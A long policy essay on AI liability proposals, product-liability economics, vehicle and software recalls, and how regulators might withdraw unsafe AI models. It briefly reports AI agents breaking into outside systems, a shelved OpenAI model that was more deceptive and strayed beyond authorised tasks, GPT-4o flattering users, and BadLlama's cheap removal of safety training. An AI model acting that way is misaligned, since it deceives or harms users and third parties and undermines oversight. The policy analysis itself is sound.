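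U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill has four routes to liability, according to Drug and Device Law Blog (2025): negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective condition that is "unreasonably dangerous". According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, design claims could rest on a reasonable alternative design, much as in the 1998 Restatement. A business that used the system could have a claim against it dismissed if the developer was available and solvent (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025), which directs the claim to the company best able to change the model.

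The break-ins of 2026 prompted narrower bills. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that both developers and operators of agents could face criminal as well as civil liability. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make developers pay for harm by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) noted in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue, which is what a company in Hugging Face's position would need.

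| Proposal | Does reasonable care protect the developer? | Is the sum known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey A5607 | No | Only for breaches of specific requirements |
| New Jersey A5090 | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Often, because care affects whether the design is defective | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes on its negligence routes; no on its strict route, but the claimant must prove a defect | No |
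| Hawley–Murphy bill | Yes | None reported |
| CLAIM Act draft | No | None reported |

None of these proposals combines a precise trigger with a known sum for the injury. A Rhode Island bill, S0358, would make the trigger clearer in a different way. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), the developer would pay for injuries to people who weren't using the model if the same conduct by a human would have been negligent or intentional. The court would judge the AI's conduct and could ignore the developer's. This test would have suited the break-ins well, because courts know how to judge a person who enters someone else's computer, but it would be less useful for a task that no person could do.

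*Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Democrats were preparing further bills, including on company liability, that could follow their takeover of Congress in January.

### The case against special rules for AI

In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) objects to treating AI differently from other tools. A job applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a prejudiced manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. Lyons mainly criticizes Colorado's AI law, which required businesses to take detailed steps against algorithmic discrimination. Even a business that took every step would get only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

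Lyons expects such laws to discourage businesses from using AI where it might do the most good, because an algorithm is easier to test and correct than a biased manager. Lyons also expects them to favour large companies, which can afford the audits, lawyers and insurance. Lyons prefers Utah's approach, under which a company can't escape consumer protection law by blaming its AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by Ball (2025), likewise relies on clarifying the common law, which judges develop through cases.

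This is a good argument against giving a rejected applicant different rights depending on the tool used to reject him, but it is weaker against the CLAIM Act. If a human employee hacked a competitor, the competitor could sue someone under existing law, but if an AI agent does so without anybody intending it, there may be nobody to sue. Lyons accepts that when AI exposes a gap in legal protection, "the fault is with the law". Equal treatment would then require a new law.

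### Safe harbours and caps

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. According to AI Frontiers, California's SB 813 proposed one for developers who complied with third-party standards. A safe harbour gives companies the certainty of a bright line, but if its conditions included a poor test, a developer could pass the test and owe nothing to the people its model hurt.

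Other proposals make liability depend on who was using the system. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill in 2025 to protect developers from liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors, rely on their products. NBC News reported that the protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. The doctor would bear more of the risk, although she can't inspect the model and the developer can. A federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum would also protect developers from liability when a third party misuses their tools. This is hard to reconcile with Bessent's view that creators should be liable for what they build.

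A cap limits the amount a company can owe. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. These provide roughly $16 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond that. The cap lets them calculate their worst case, but it also weakens their reason to prevent accidents that would cost more than the cap. Government licensing and regular inspections partly make up for this in the nuclear industry, but AI developers face neither. The EU's 1985 rules let countries cap a maker's total liability for injuries from the same defect, but the new Directive does not.

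### Does liability make products safer or stop people making them?

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their spending on research. Low and moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent. A plausible reason is that companies redesign a product when the claims are manageable and abandon it when they aren't. But the study measured innovation rather than injuries, and its data come from a time when software was a small part of most products.

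In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) questioned how much product liability improves safety. They argued that makers of widely sold products already have good reasons to be careful, because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators set safety rules. The few statistical studies they found, on private aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, did not show that liability had made the products safer. They also estimated that for every dollar an injured person receives, about another dollar goes on legal and administrative costs.

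Goldberg and Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that the conclusion was too sweeping to rest on so few studies. They argued that markets and regulators miss dangers, and that a person is entitled to hold a company to account for wronging them, whatever the effect on accident rates.

Both of Polinsky and Shavell's substitutes for liability are weak for AI. Customers may avoid a model that harms them, but they have much less reason to avoid one that breaks into a stranger's computer. Regulators have only begun to write safety rules. But the high legal costs would probably apply to AI too, and technical evidence about a model's behaviour could raise them.

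The clearest evidence that liability can harm innovation comes from medical implants. DuPont supplied small amounts of Teflon to a company that made jaw implants. When the implants failed and their maker went bankrupt around 1990, hundreds of patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of the cases but spent millions of dollars defending them, and several large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found that patenting of implants fell by about a third compared with other medical devices. The suppliers' patenting of polymers did not fall significantly. In 1998 Congress passed a law that lets suppliers leave most such lawsuits early.

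The suppliers withdrew because a few cents' worth of material exposed them to claims worth millions. A leading AI developer earns far more from its models, so it is unlikely to stop selling them, but it might refuse to serve hospitals if each one could expose it to unlimited claims. The Future of Life Institute's shared liability could have that effect. But less liability can also reduce innovation. In an earlier paper, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell after American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, presumably because these customers had less reason to pay for safer devices.

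### A schedule of injuries

The United States already has a liability scheme, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, that sets in advance what triggers payment and part of the amount. Lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market in the 1980s, and Congress created the program in 1986 to keep vaccines available and pay injured people more quickly.

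The programme uses a table that lists vaccines, injuries and time limits. For example, if anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, begins within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The claimant does not have to prove a defect or carelessness, though the government can try to show that something else caused the injury. The programme pays $250,000 for a death and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, while compensation for medical costs and lost earnings depends on the case. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, funds the programme, which has awarded more than $5 billion since 1988.

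The table simplifies claims only for the injuries it lists. Someone with another injury has to prove causation to a court official, often with expert witnesses. As officials narrowed parts of the table in the 1990s, more claims fell outside it. GAO found in 2014 that most claims since 1999 had taken years to resolve. The $250,000 limits have stayed the same since 1986, while prices have more than doubled.

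An AI table could start with unauthorised access to a computer system. If logs showed that a developer's agent had entered without permission, the developer would pay the cost of the investigation and a fixed sum, regardless of defects or intent. False statements about real people might also suit a table. A chatbot's effect on someone's mental health would not, because no one could safely presume after any set period that the chatbot was the cause.

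Congress should not copy the way the vaccine programme raises its money. Every manufacturer pays the same tax whether or not its vaccine causes more injuries than others, so the scheme compensates people but gives a company little reason to make its vaccine safer. The FDA regulates the safety of vaccines, but an AI scheme would need to charge each developer for the injuries its own models caused.

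### Where liability fails as a deterrent

#### Harm larger than the company

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. But if the developer can pay only $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, its expected loss is $10 million, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Strict liability doesn't change this, because the developer still can't pay more than $100 billion.

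Weil proposes collecting the missing $990 million through smaller accidents caused by the same kind of failure. If there is a 10 percent chance of an accident that does $50 million of damage, a court could add $9.9 billion in punitive damages to the compensation. The developer's expected payment would rise by $990 million, giving it a reason to prevent the larger disaster too.

The calculation is correct, but the court would need to know the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If an expert put it at 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages would fall to $990 million. That is 198 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Legislators would probably have to change the law before any judge could award damages this way, and the Court's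 constitutional limit might still apply.

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them and charge more for dangerous models. But no insurer could cover $10 trillion, and some want to avoid insuring AI altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

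#### Harm spread thinly or hard to trace

Many people with small losses may never sue. If a faulty hiring tool costs 100,000 applicants $300 each, the total harm is $30 million, but no single claim is worth a lawyer's time. The applicants may not even know that an AI system rejected them. *Liability rules and standards*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, notes that harm from an AI system can be hard to prove or even recognize. Class actions let many people sue together, but companies often use their terms of service to prevent such suits.

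Strict liability gives a developer less reason to take care when some harm never leads to a successful claim. In the first example, suppose that only 30 percent of the harm does. Under strict liability, the developer would pay $6 million without the filter and $7.4 million with it ($5 million for the filter and $2.4 million in claims), so it would leave the filter out. Under negligence, it would still pay $6 million without the filter but only $5 million with it, because a careful developer owes nothing. Negligence therefore gives the better incentive here, provided that victims can prove carelessness as easily as they can prove harm. Carelessness is usually harder to prove, which may reverse the result.

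Liability is hardest to prove when the misuse is deliberate. If someone releases a dangerous virus, investigators may never learn whether he had help from an AI model, or which one. The developer would also argue that the criminal was responsible. The Institute for Law & AI told senators that existing law will not do enough to deter malicious and criminal misuse. In 1980, California's highest court considered a case in which women injured by a drug could no longer identify its maker, and it divided liability among the manufacturers by market share. Applying that rule to AI developers would be unfair, because the most popular model is not necessarily the one that helps most with weapons.

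Better records would solve part of this problem. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make developers keep logs and test results for at least six years, and if these were missing, a court could infer that they would have counted against the developer. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, favours narrow documentation duties of this kind, tied to existing law, because they add safety while doing little to hinder innovation. A duty to keep records is easy to write as a bright-line rule, and an inspector can enforce it before anyone is hurt. But records of a closed model won't help if the criminal ran an open one on his own computer.

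## Taking an unsafe AI system off the market

A company that can afford to pay for the harm it causes may keep selling a dangerous product unless someone takes it off the market. American car regulators have had the power to do this since 1966 and now use it on self-driving cars.

### How car recalls work

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for cars. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* explains that the agency does not approve vehicles before manufacturers build them. Manufacturers must recall vehicles that don't meet a federal standard or that have a safety defect. NHTSA can order a recall, but it usually persuades the manufacturer to start one.

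The maker then has to offer a free repair, write to owners within 60 days and report how many vehicles it has fixed. Owners can ignore the letter and keep driving, and many do. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that the major makers had repaired 62.1 percent of the light vehicles they recalled in 2018–22, generally measured five quarters after the repair became available. Completion seems to depend on the vehicles' age and how long owners wait for a repair to become available. NHTSA relies on the makers' counts, which it can't verify.

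### Why NHTSA turned from rules to recalls

Congress created NHTSA mainly to write performance standards that would force carmakers to develop safer cars. Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, describe how the courts upset this plan. NHTSA lost six of the ten cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted evidence that a new technology worked in ordinary use, but a rule meant to force its development has to come before that evidence exists. In 1972 a court struck down most of a rule requiring airbags or other automatic protection because the prescribed test wasn't objective enough.

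The ruling left in place the ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until people fastened their seat belts. Safety advocates thought it might save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers hated it and Congress banned it in 1974.

The courts gave NHTSA much more leeway on recalls than on rules. They let it establish a defect by showing that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed, even if it could not explain the failures and nobody had crashed. The agency responded by writing fewer rules and pressing for more recalls. Makers recalled about 162 million vehicles and items of equipment for safety defects from 1966 to 1985, and 641 million from 1986 to 2015. When NHTSA returned to writing rules around 2000, it mostly required technology that makers were already installing.

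Coglianese disputed this account before a Senate subcommittee in 2013, arguing that lawsuits could hardly have frightened the agency when only about 2 percent of its rules were challenged in court. Mashaw and Harfst reply that makers had no reason to sue over rules that required nothing new. Their reply is persuasive about the later rules, but it doesn't prove that court defeats caused the earlier retreat, since the Reagan administration also wanted less regulation.

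A recall law that lets regulators count failures without having to explain them would suit AI, but courts have limited NHTSA's recall power in ways that could matter for AI too. In 1988 a court refused to order a recall of General Motors cars whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early in braking, partly because comparable cars were no better. If the agency wanted to correct a weakness shared by the whole industry, it had to write a rule. Models from four developers broke into outside systems in 2026, so a developer facing a similar recall law could argue that its model was no worse than the others.

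In 1998 a court blocked the recall of Chrysler cars for violating a seat belt anchorage standard, because NHTSA had not given Chrysler clear enough notice of how it would test the anchorages. An AI developer could make the same objection to automatic withdrawal. Regulators could keep the test questions secret, but they would have to publish the method, including which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets.

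#### Which saved more lives?

The evidence is better for safety standards than for recalls. Charles Kahane, a NHTSA statistician, estimated in 2015 that car safety technologies had saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. His estimate includes technology that manufacturers fitted voluntarily, so the standards account for only part of the total.

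No comparable estimate exists for recalls. McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, wrote that nobody, including NHTSA, knew whether the benefits of recalls justified their costs. Mashaw and Harfst put those costs at about $4 billion a year, compared with roughly $5.5 billion for the agency's major rules. They cite one statistical study, by Bae and Benitez-Silva, suggesting that recalling a model reduced its accidents by about 10 percent, but note concerns that the study had not accounted for other causes.

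Recalls of ordinary cars probably have a small effect, because the condition of the vehicle accounted for only 2.4 percent of crashes in a federal survey, and some of those vehicles were badly maintained rather than defective. Driver error and road conditions accounted for about 95 percent. In a self-driving car, however, the driver is part of the product, so bad driving can be a defect shared by every car running the same software. Recalls should therefore matter more for AI than they have for brakes and steering, if the repair works.

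### Recalls of driving software

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. The DMV found that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had not at first shown them video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars for a software update. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the driverless service in December 2024, before it had restarted.

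Federal regulators took much longer to deal with Tesla. NHTSA began investigating crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in August 2021. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 by sending them an update over the internet that added warnings and checks on whether drivers were paying attention. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had continued to crash.

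A recall for a software fault no longer has to depend on the owner's cooperation. GAO reported that NHTSA officials were seeing a growing number of recalls that makers could carry out by remote update. Some faults still have to be fixed in a garage. TechRadar's *'Currently under development'* reported that this was the case for more than 20,000 Teslas with illegally bright headlights.

#### Waymo's recalls

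Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update all of them itself. In late summer 2025 it released software that sometimes made a car move off while a school bus was still stopped with its lights flashing. Engineers identified the fault in October, and every affected car had a corrected version by 17 November. Waymo did not decide to recall the 3,067 cars until 2 December, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall therefore served only to report a completed repair, since there were no other owners to notify.

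The problem continued after Waymo said it had updated the software. Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). In January a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past children boarding the bus, according to the federal accident investigator's preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A software recall could not have corrected the worker's mistake.

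Waymo's cars also kept driving into freeway roadworks. After several incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, the company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records.

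On 5 November three Waymos entered another closed stretch of freeway, and the next day one tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo said the roadworks incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it had restricted freeway service in its other markets too (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

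Waymo issued two more federal recalls days after the ban became public (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo was still developing a remedy for the problem with closed lanes (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

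The DMV decided within six days, without waiting for anyone to get hurt. It removed only the dangerous function, so Waymo could keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets. Waymo had done something similar itself. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads, so Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix.

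Remote updates make the percentage of recalled cars that have been repaired nearly useless as a measure of safety. Waymo can repair every car in a recall within a fortnight, compared with 62 percent of ordinary vehicles after more than a year. But the same behaviour can reappear in Waymo's cars a few months later, so a regulator needs to count how often the fault returns.

### Ways to withdraw a general-purpose model

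A developer that hosts its own model has even more control than Waymo, because customers never possess the product. It could withdraw the model in several ways:

- Blocking release. Nobody depends on the model yet, so this costs users least, but there is also no evidence from ordinary use. The developer may still be using the model internally.
- Restricting a function. The developer could switch off web browsing, refuse questions about viruses or limit a capability to approved customers. This works only if the danger stays within that function.
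- Rolling back to an earlier version. It is quick if the old version is still available and the fault is new. It won't help with a weakness that both versions share.
- Ending hosted access for everyone. This stops ordinary use of a closed model almost immediately, including all its harmless uses.
- Deleting the model. Nobody can then steal it or quietly restore it, but nobody can study what went wrong either. Investigators would need a sealed copy first.

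According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the release of models failing high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". Regulators deciding whether to block a release have only test results. When deciding whether to reverse one, they also have evidence from incidents, but withdrawing a model is more disruptive than blocking it.

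#### Withdrawals by OpenAI

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas, and on 28 April the company began restoring the previous version. It later said that its automated tests and trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

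A bright-line rule would not have caught the flattery in advance, because nobody had written one against it. A cautious manager might have listened to the testers. Once the complaints arrived, OpenAI could act within three days because it had a familiar version ready and didn't need anyone's permission.

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

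This is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release voluntarily. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and a competitor with the same results could have released the model. OpenAI also had less to lose than a company with only one model to sell.

#### National blocks

Several governments have blocked chatbots without any special AI safety law.

| Block | Who decided, and on what grounds | How quickly | What followed |
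|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority, under privacy law | Ten days after a leak of users' data | OpenAI restored access after four weeks, with new privacy notices and age checks |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | The same authority, under privacy law | Two days after asking the company for information | People could still download the company's models |
| DeepSeek's app in South Korea, 2025 | Privacy regulator, with the company's agreement | Within weeks of the app's launch | New downloads resumed after about ten weeks; existing users had kept access |
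| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Communications authorities, over sexual images of real people made without consent | Within weeks of the images spreading | Both countries restored access within about three weeks, after promises of safeguards |

In these cases, officials applying fairly general laws acted within days or weeks, so a quick decision doesn't require a fixed consequence. But none of the officials had to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and they were acting against foreign companies. An American official who wanted to withdraw a leading American model would face much more pressure from the developer and its investors and customers.

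South Korea withdrew the app from the market but did not recall copies already installed. That is a reasonable response to doubts about a privacy policy, but it would be a poor response to a model that was helping people attack computer systems, since the attackers would probably already have the app.

### Weights that anyone can download

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a language model, as a free download. The team removed the model within about a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. By then, people had already copied the weights and posted them elsewhere.

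Once someone has a model's weights, they can run it on their own computer without contacting the developer. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make them install it, and a court can't order people to delete their copies if it can't identify them. Safety training doesn't solve the problem because users can remove it. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) showed that a user could undo most of the safety training in one of Meta's models for less than $200 while keeping the model's general abilities.

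After a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can still remove the model from the main download sites and forbid businesses to offer it. This would reduce casual use, but it would mostly affect people who obey the law. Regulators can reliably stop a dangerous downloadable model only before its release, so any hearing has to take place then. A legislature could require developers to offer the most capable models as hosted services for some months before publishing the weights. Regulators could then learn from incidents while the developer was still able to switch the model off.

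Such a delay holds back the benefits of downloadable models. Independent researchers can examine them more closely than hosted ones, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. The hospital also doesn't have to worry that a developer or government will suddenly turn the model off.

### What happens to people who depend on the model

Italy's block of ChatGPT let economists measure the effects of a sudden withdrawal. Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. More people also began using tools to bypass internet blocks. The loss was short, but ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. A company that now relies on AI agents to answer customers or maintain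 its software might have more trouble, unless it had a backup model ready.

A hospital can't safely replace a model overnight, even if a rival offers one that scores better on general tests, because staff would have to check that the replacement handled their own records and drug names correctly. Medical device recalls have had a similar problem. In 2021, Philips recalled millions of breathing devices because foam inside them could break down. It told patients on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop treatment before speaking to a doctor, since stopping could have killed them sooner than the foam.

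Some people depend on a model emotionally. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested that they had lost a companion. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. The users' distress was real, but some of the features that encouraged attachment may also have made the model risky for vulnerable people. A regulator shouldn't treat attachment as proof that a product is good for its users, but it is a reason to give them notice before withdrawing a model, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

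An AI law could make withdrawal less disruptive by requiring developers to keep a tested earlier version of their system ready, and requiring hospitals and other essential services to practise switching to it. These duties would also make the threat of withdrawal more credible, because officials would have less reason to fear carrying it out.

### Withdrawing first or holding a hearing first

Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator receives evidence that a model has crossed a safety line, and a proper review will take 30 days. Leaving an unsafe model on the market would cost the public $40 million a day. Withdrawing a safe one would cost $10 million a day. The regulator should withdraw the model during the review if:

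chance that it is unsafe > cost of withdrawing a safe model ÷ (cost of withdrawing a safe model + cost of leaving an unsafe one)

Here the threshold is 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, waiting has an expected cost of $600 million, compared with $150 million for withdrawing first. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected cost is $60 million for waiting and $285 million for withdrawing first.

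Under an automatic rule, regulators make this choice once, for all cases. The rule works well if most models that trigger it are unsafe, and badly if most are safe. When the possible harm is catastrophic, however, even weak evidence of danger may be enough to justify removal. If leaving an unsafe model on the market would cost $10 billion a day, the threshold for removing a model falls to about a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is unsafe.

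A narrower measure also lowers the threshold. Suppose the regulator could remove the danger by switching off one function, which would cost $1 million a day if the model was safe. The regulator should switch it off if the chance of danger is above about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the expected cost of restricting the function is $28.5 million, less than half the expected cost of waiting. Automatic restrictions are therefore much easier to justify than automatic withdrawal.

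#### What due process requires

American law doesn't always require a hearing before the government acts. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed city officials to seize and destroy poultry they considered rotten without first holding a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) involved something closer to an automatic penalty. New York had suspended a trainer for 15 days after one of his racehorses failed a drug test. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, but ruled that it had to provide a prompt one afterwards, which the state's law did not guarantee.

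A similar arrangement would probably be lawful for AI if the trigger was reliable and the hearing came quickly. The best design is probably an automatic restriction on the function involved, with a hearing before an independent judge within ten days. The government would have to justify anything longer or broader. In an emergency, officials could still withdraw the whole model at once, but they would have to explain why restricting the function wasn't enough.

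The main objection is that ten days may be too short to investigate a complicated model. The developer has most of the evidence and could delay handing it over. The law could automatically extend the restriction for each day the developer is late, which would also give the developer a strong reason to cooperate.

#### Returning to the market

Russell would keep a system off the market until its developer showed that the violation would not happen again. The DMV has set a somewhat easier condition for Waymo, which must prove that it can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. But "reliably" is a legal standard, and the DMV has given no timetable for its review.

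The conditions for returning a product to the market can be much more specific, even when officials used their judgment to suspend it. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. The November 2020 order that let it fly again listed the software changes, rewiring, pilot training and checks that each airline had to complete. These requirements took 20 months to establish.

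A short trial is not enough to reveal a rare fault. Waymo's cars had been back on freeways for 19 weeks when three of them entered the closed stretch in November, so two weeks without an incident in July would have been misleading. Regulators could let a product return in stages, first with a few cars or customers and then with more, and extend each stage until the product had been used enough to reveal the fault. If the fault recurred, the restriction could return automatically. A bright-line rule suits this case because the regulator has already decided that the behaviour is unsafe and the company has already had its hearing.

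### Comparing the two approaches

To compare withdrawing a product before a hearing with withdrawing it afterward, regulators could record when each suspected fault first showed signs, when the company or an official restricted the product, when the product returned to the market, and when the fault next occurred. They would also need to record the harm between those dates. Automatic triggers for withdrawal would look better if most of the harm happened while officials were deciding, but if most of it happened after the product returned, faster withdrawal would achieve little without a better test for letting products back on the market.

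Waymo's roadworks record suggests that the weakness is in the test for letting a system return. The company or the DMV restricted freeway driving within days of each set of incidents in April, May and November, but after each of the first two restrictions, cars drove into roadworks again. This record covers only one company and one kind of fault, though, and Tesla's recall shows that a federal investigation can take years.

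Comparing states with different laws could provide broader evidence, but companies may follow one state's restrictions in other states too. Waymo restricted freeway driving in states that had not ordered it to, so its record there can't show what would have happened without California's order. Regulators could instead test a proposed automatic rule against past incidents to see how often it would have applied before officials acted, and how often it would have suspended a product that later proved safe.

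False alarms are the hardest part to measure because a suspended model causes no incidents, whether it was dangerous or harmless. Its supporters and critics can therefore both claim to have been right. Independent testers would have to keep examining the model in a sealed environment during the suspension to find out whether it was dangerous, without knowing whether an automatic rule or an official had suspended it. If they found that most of the models suspended by automatic rules were safe, legislators should require a hearing before suspension, at least for faults that could not cause a catastrophe.
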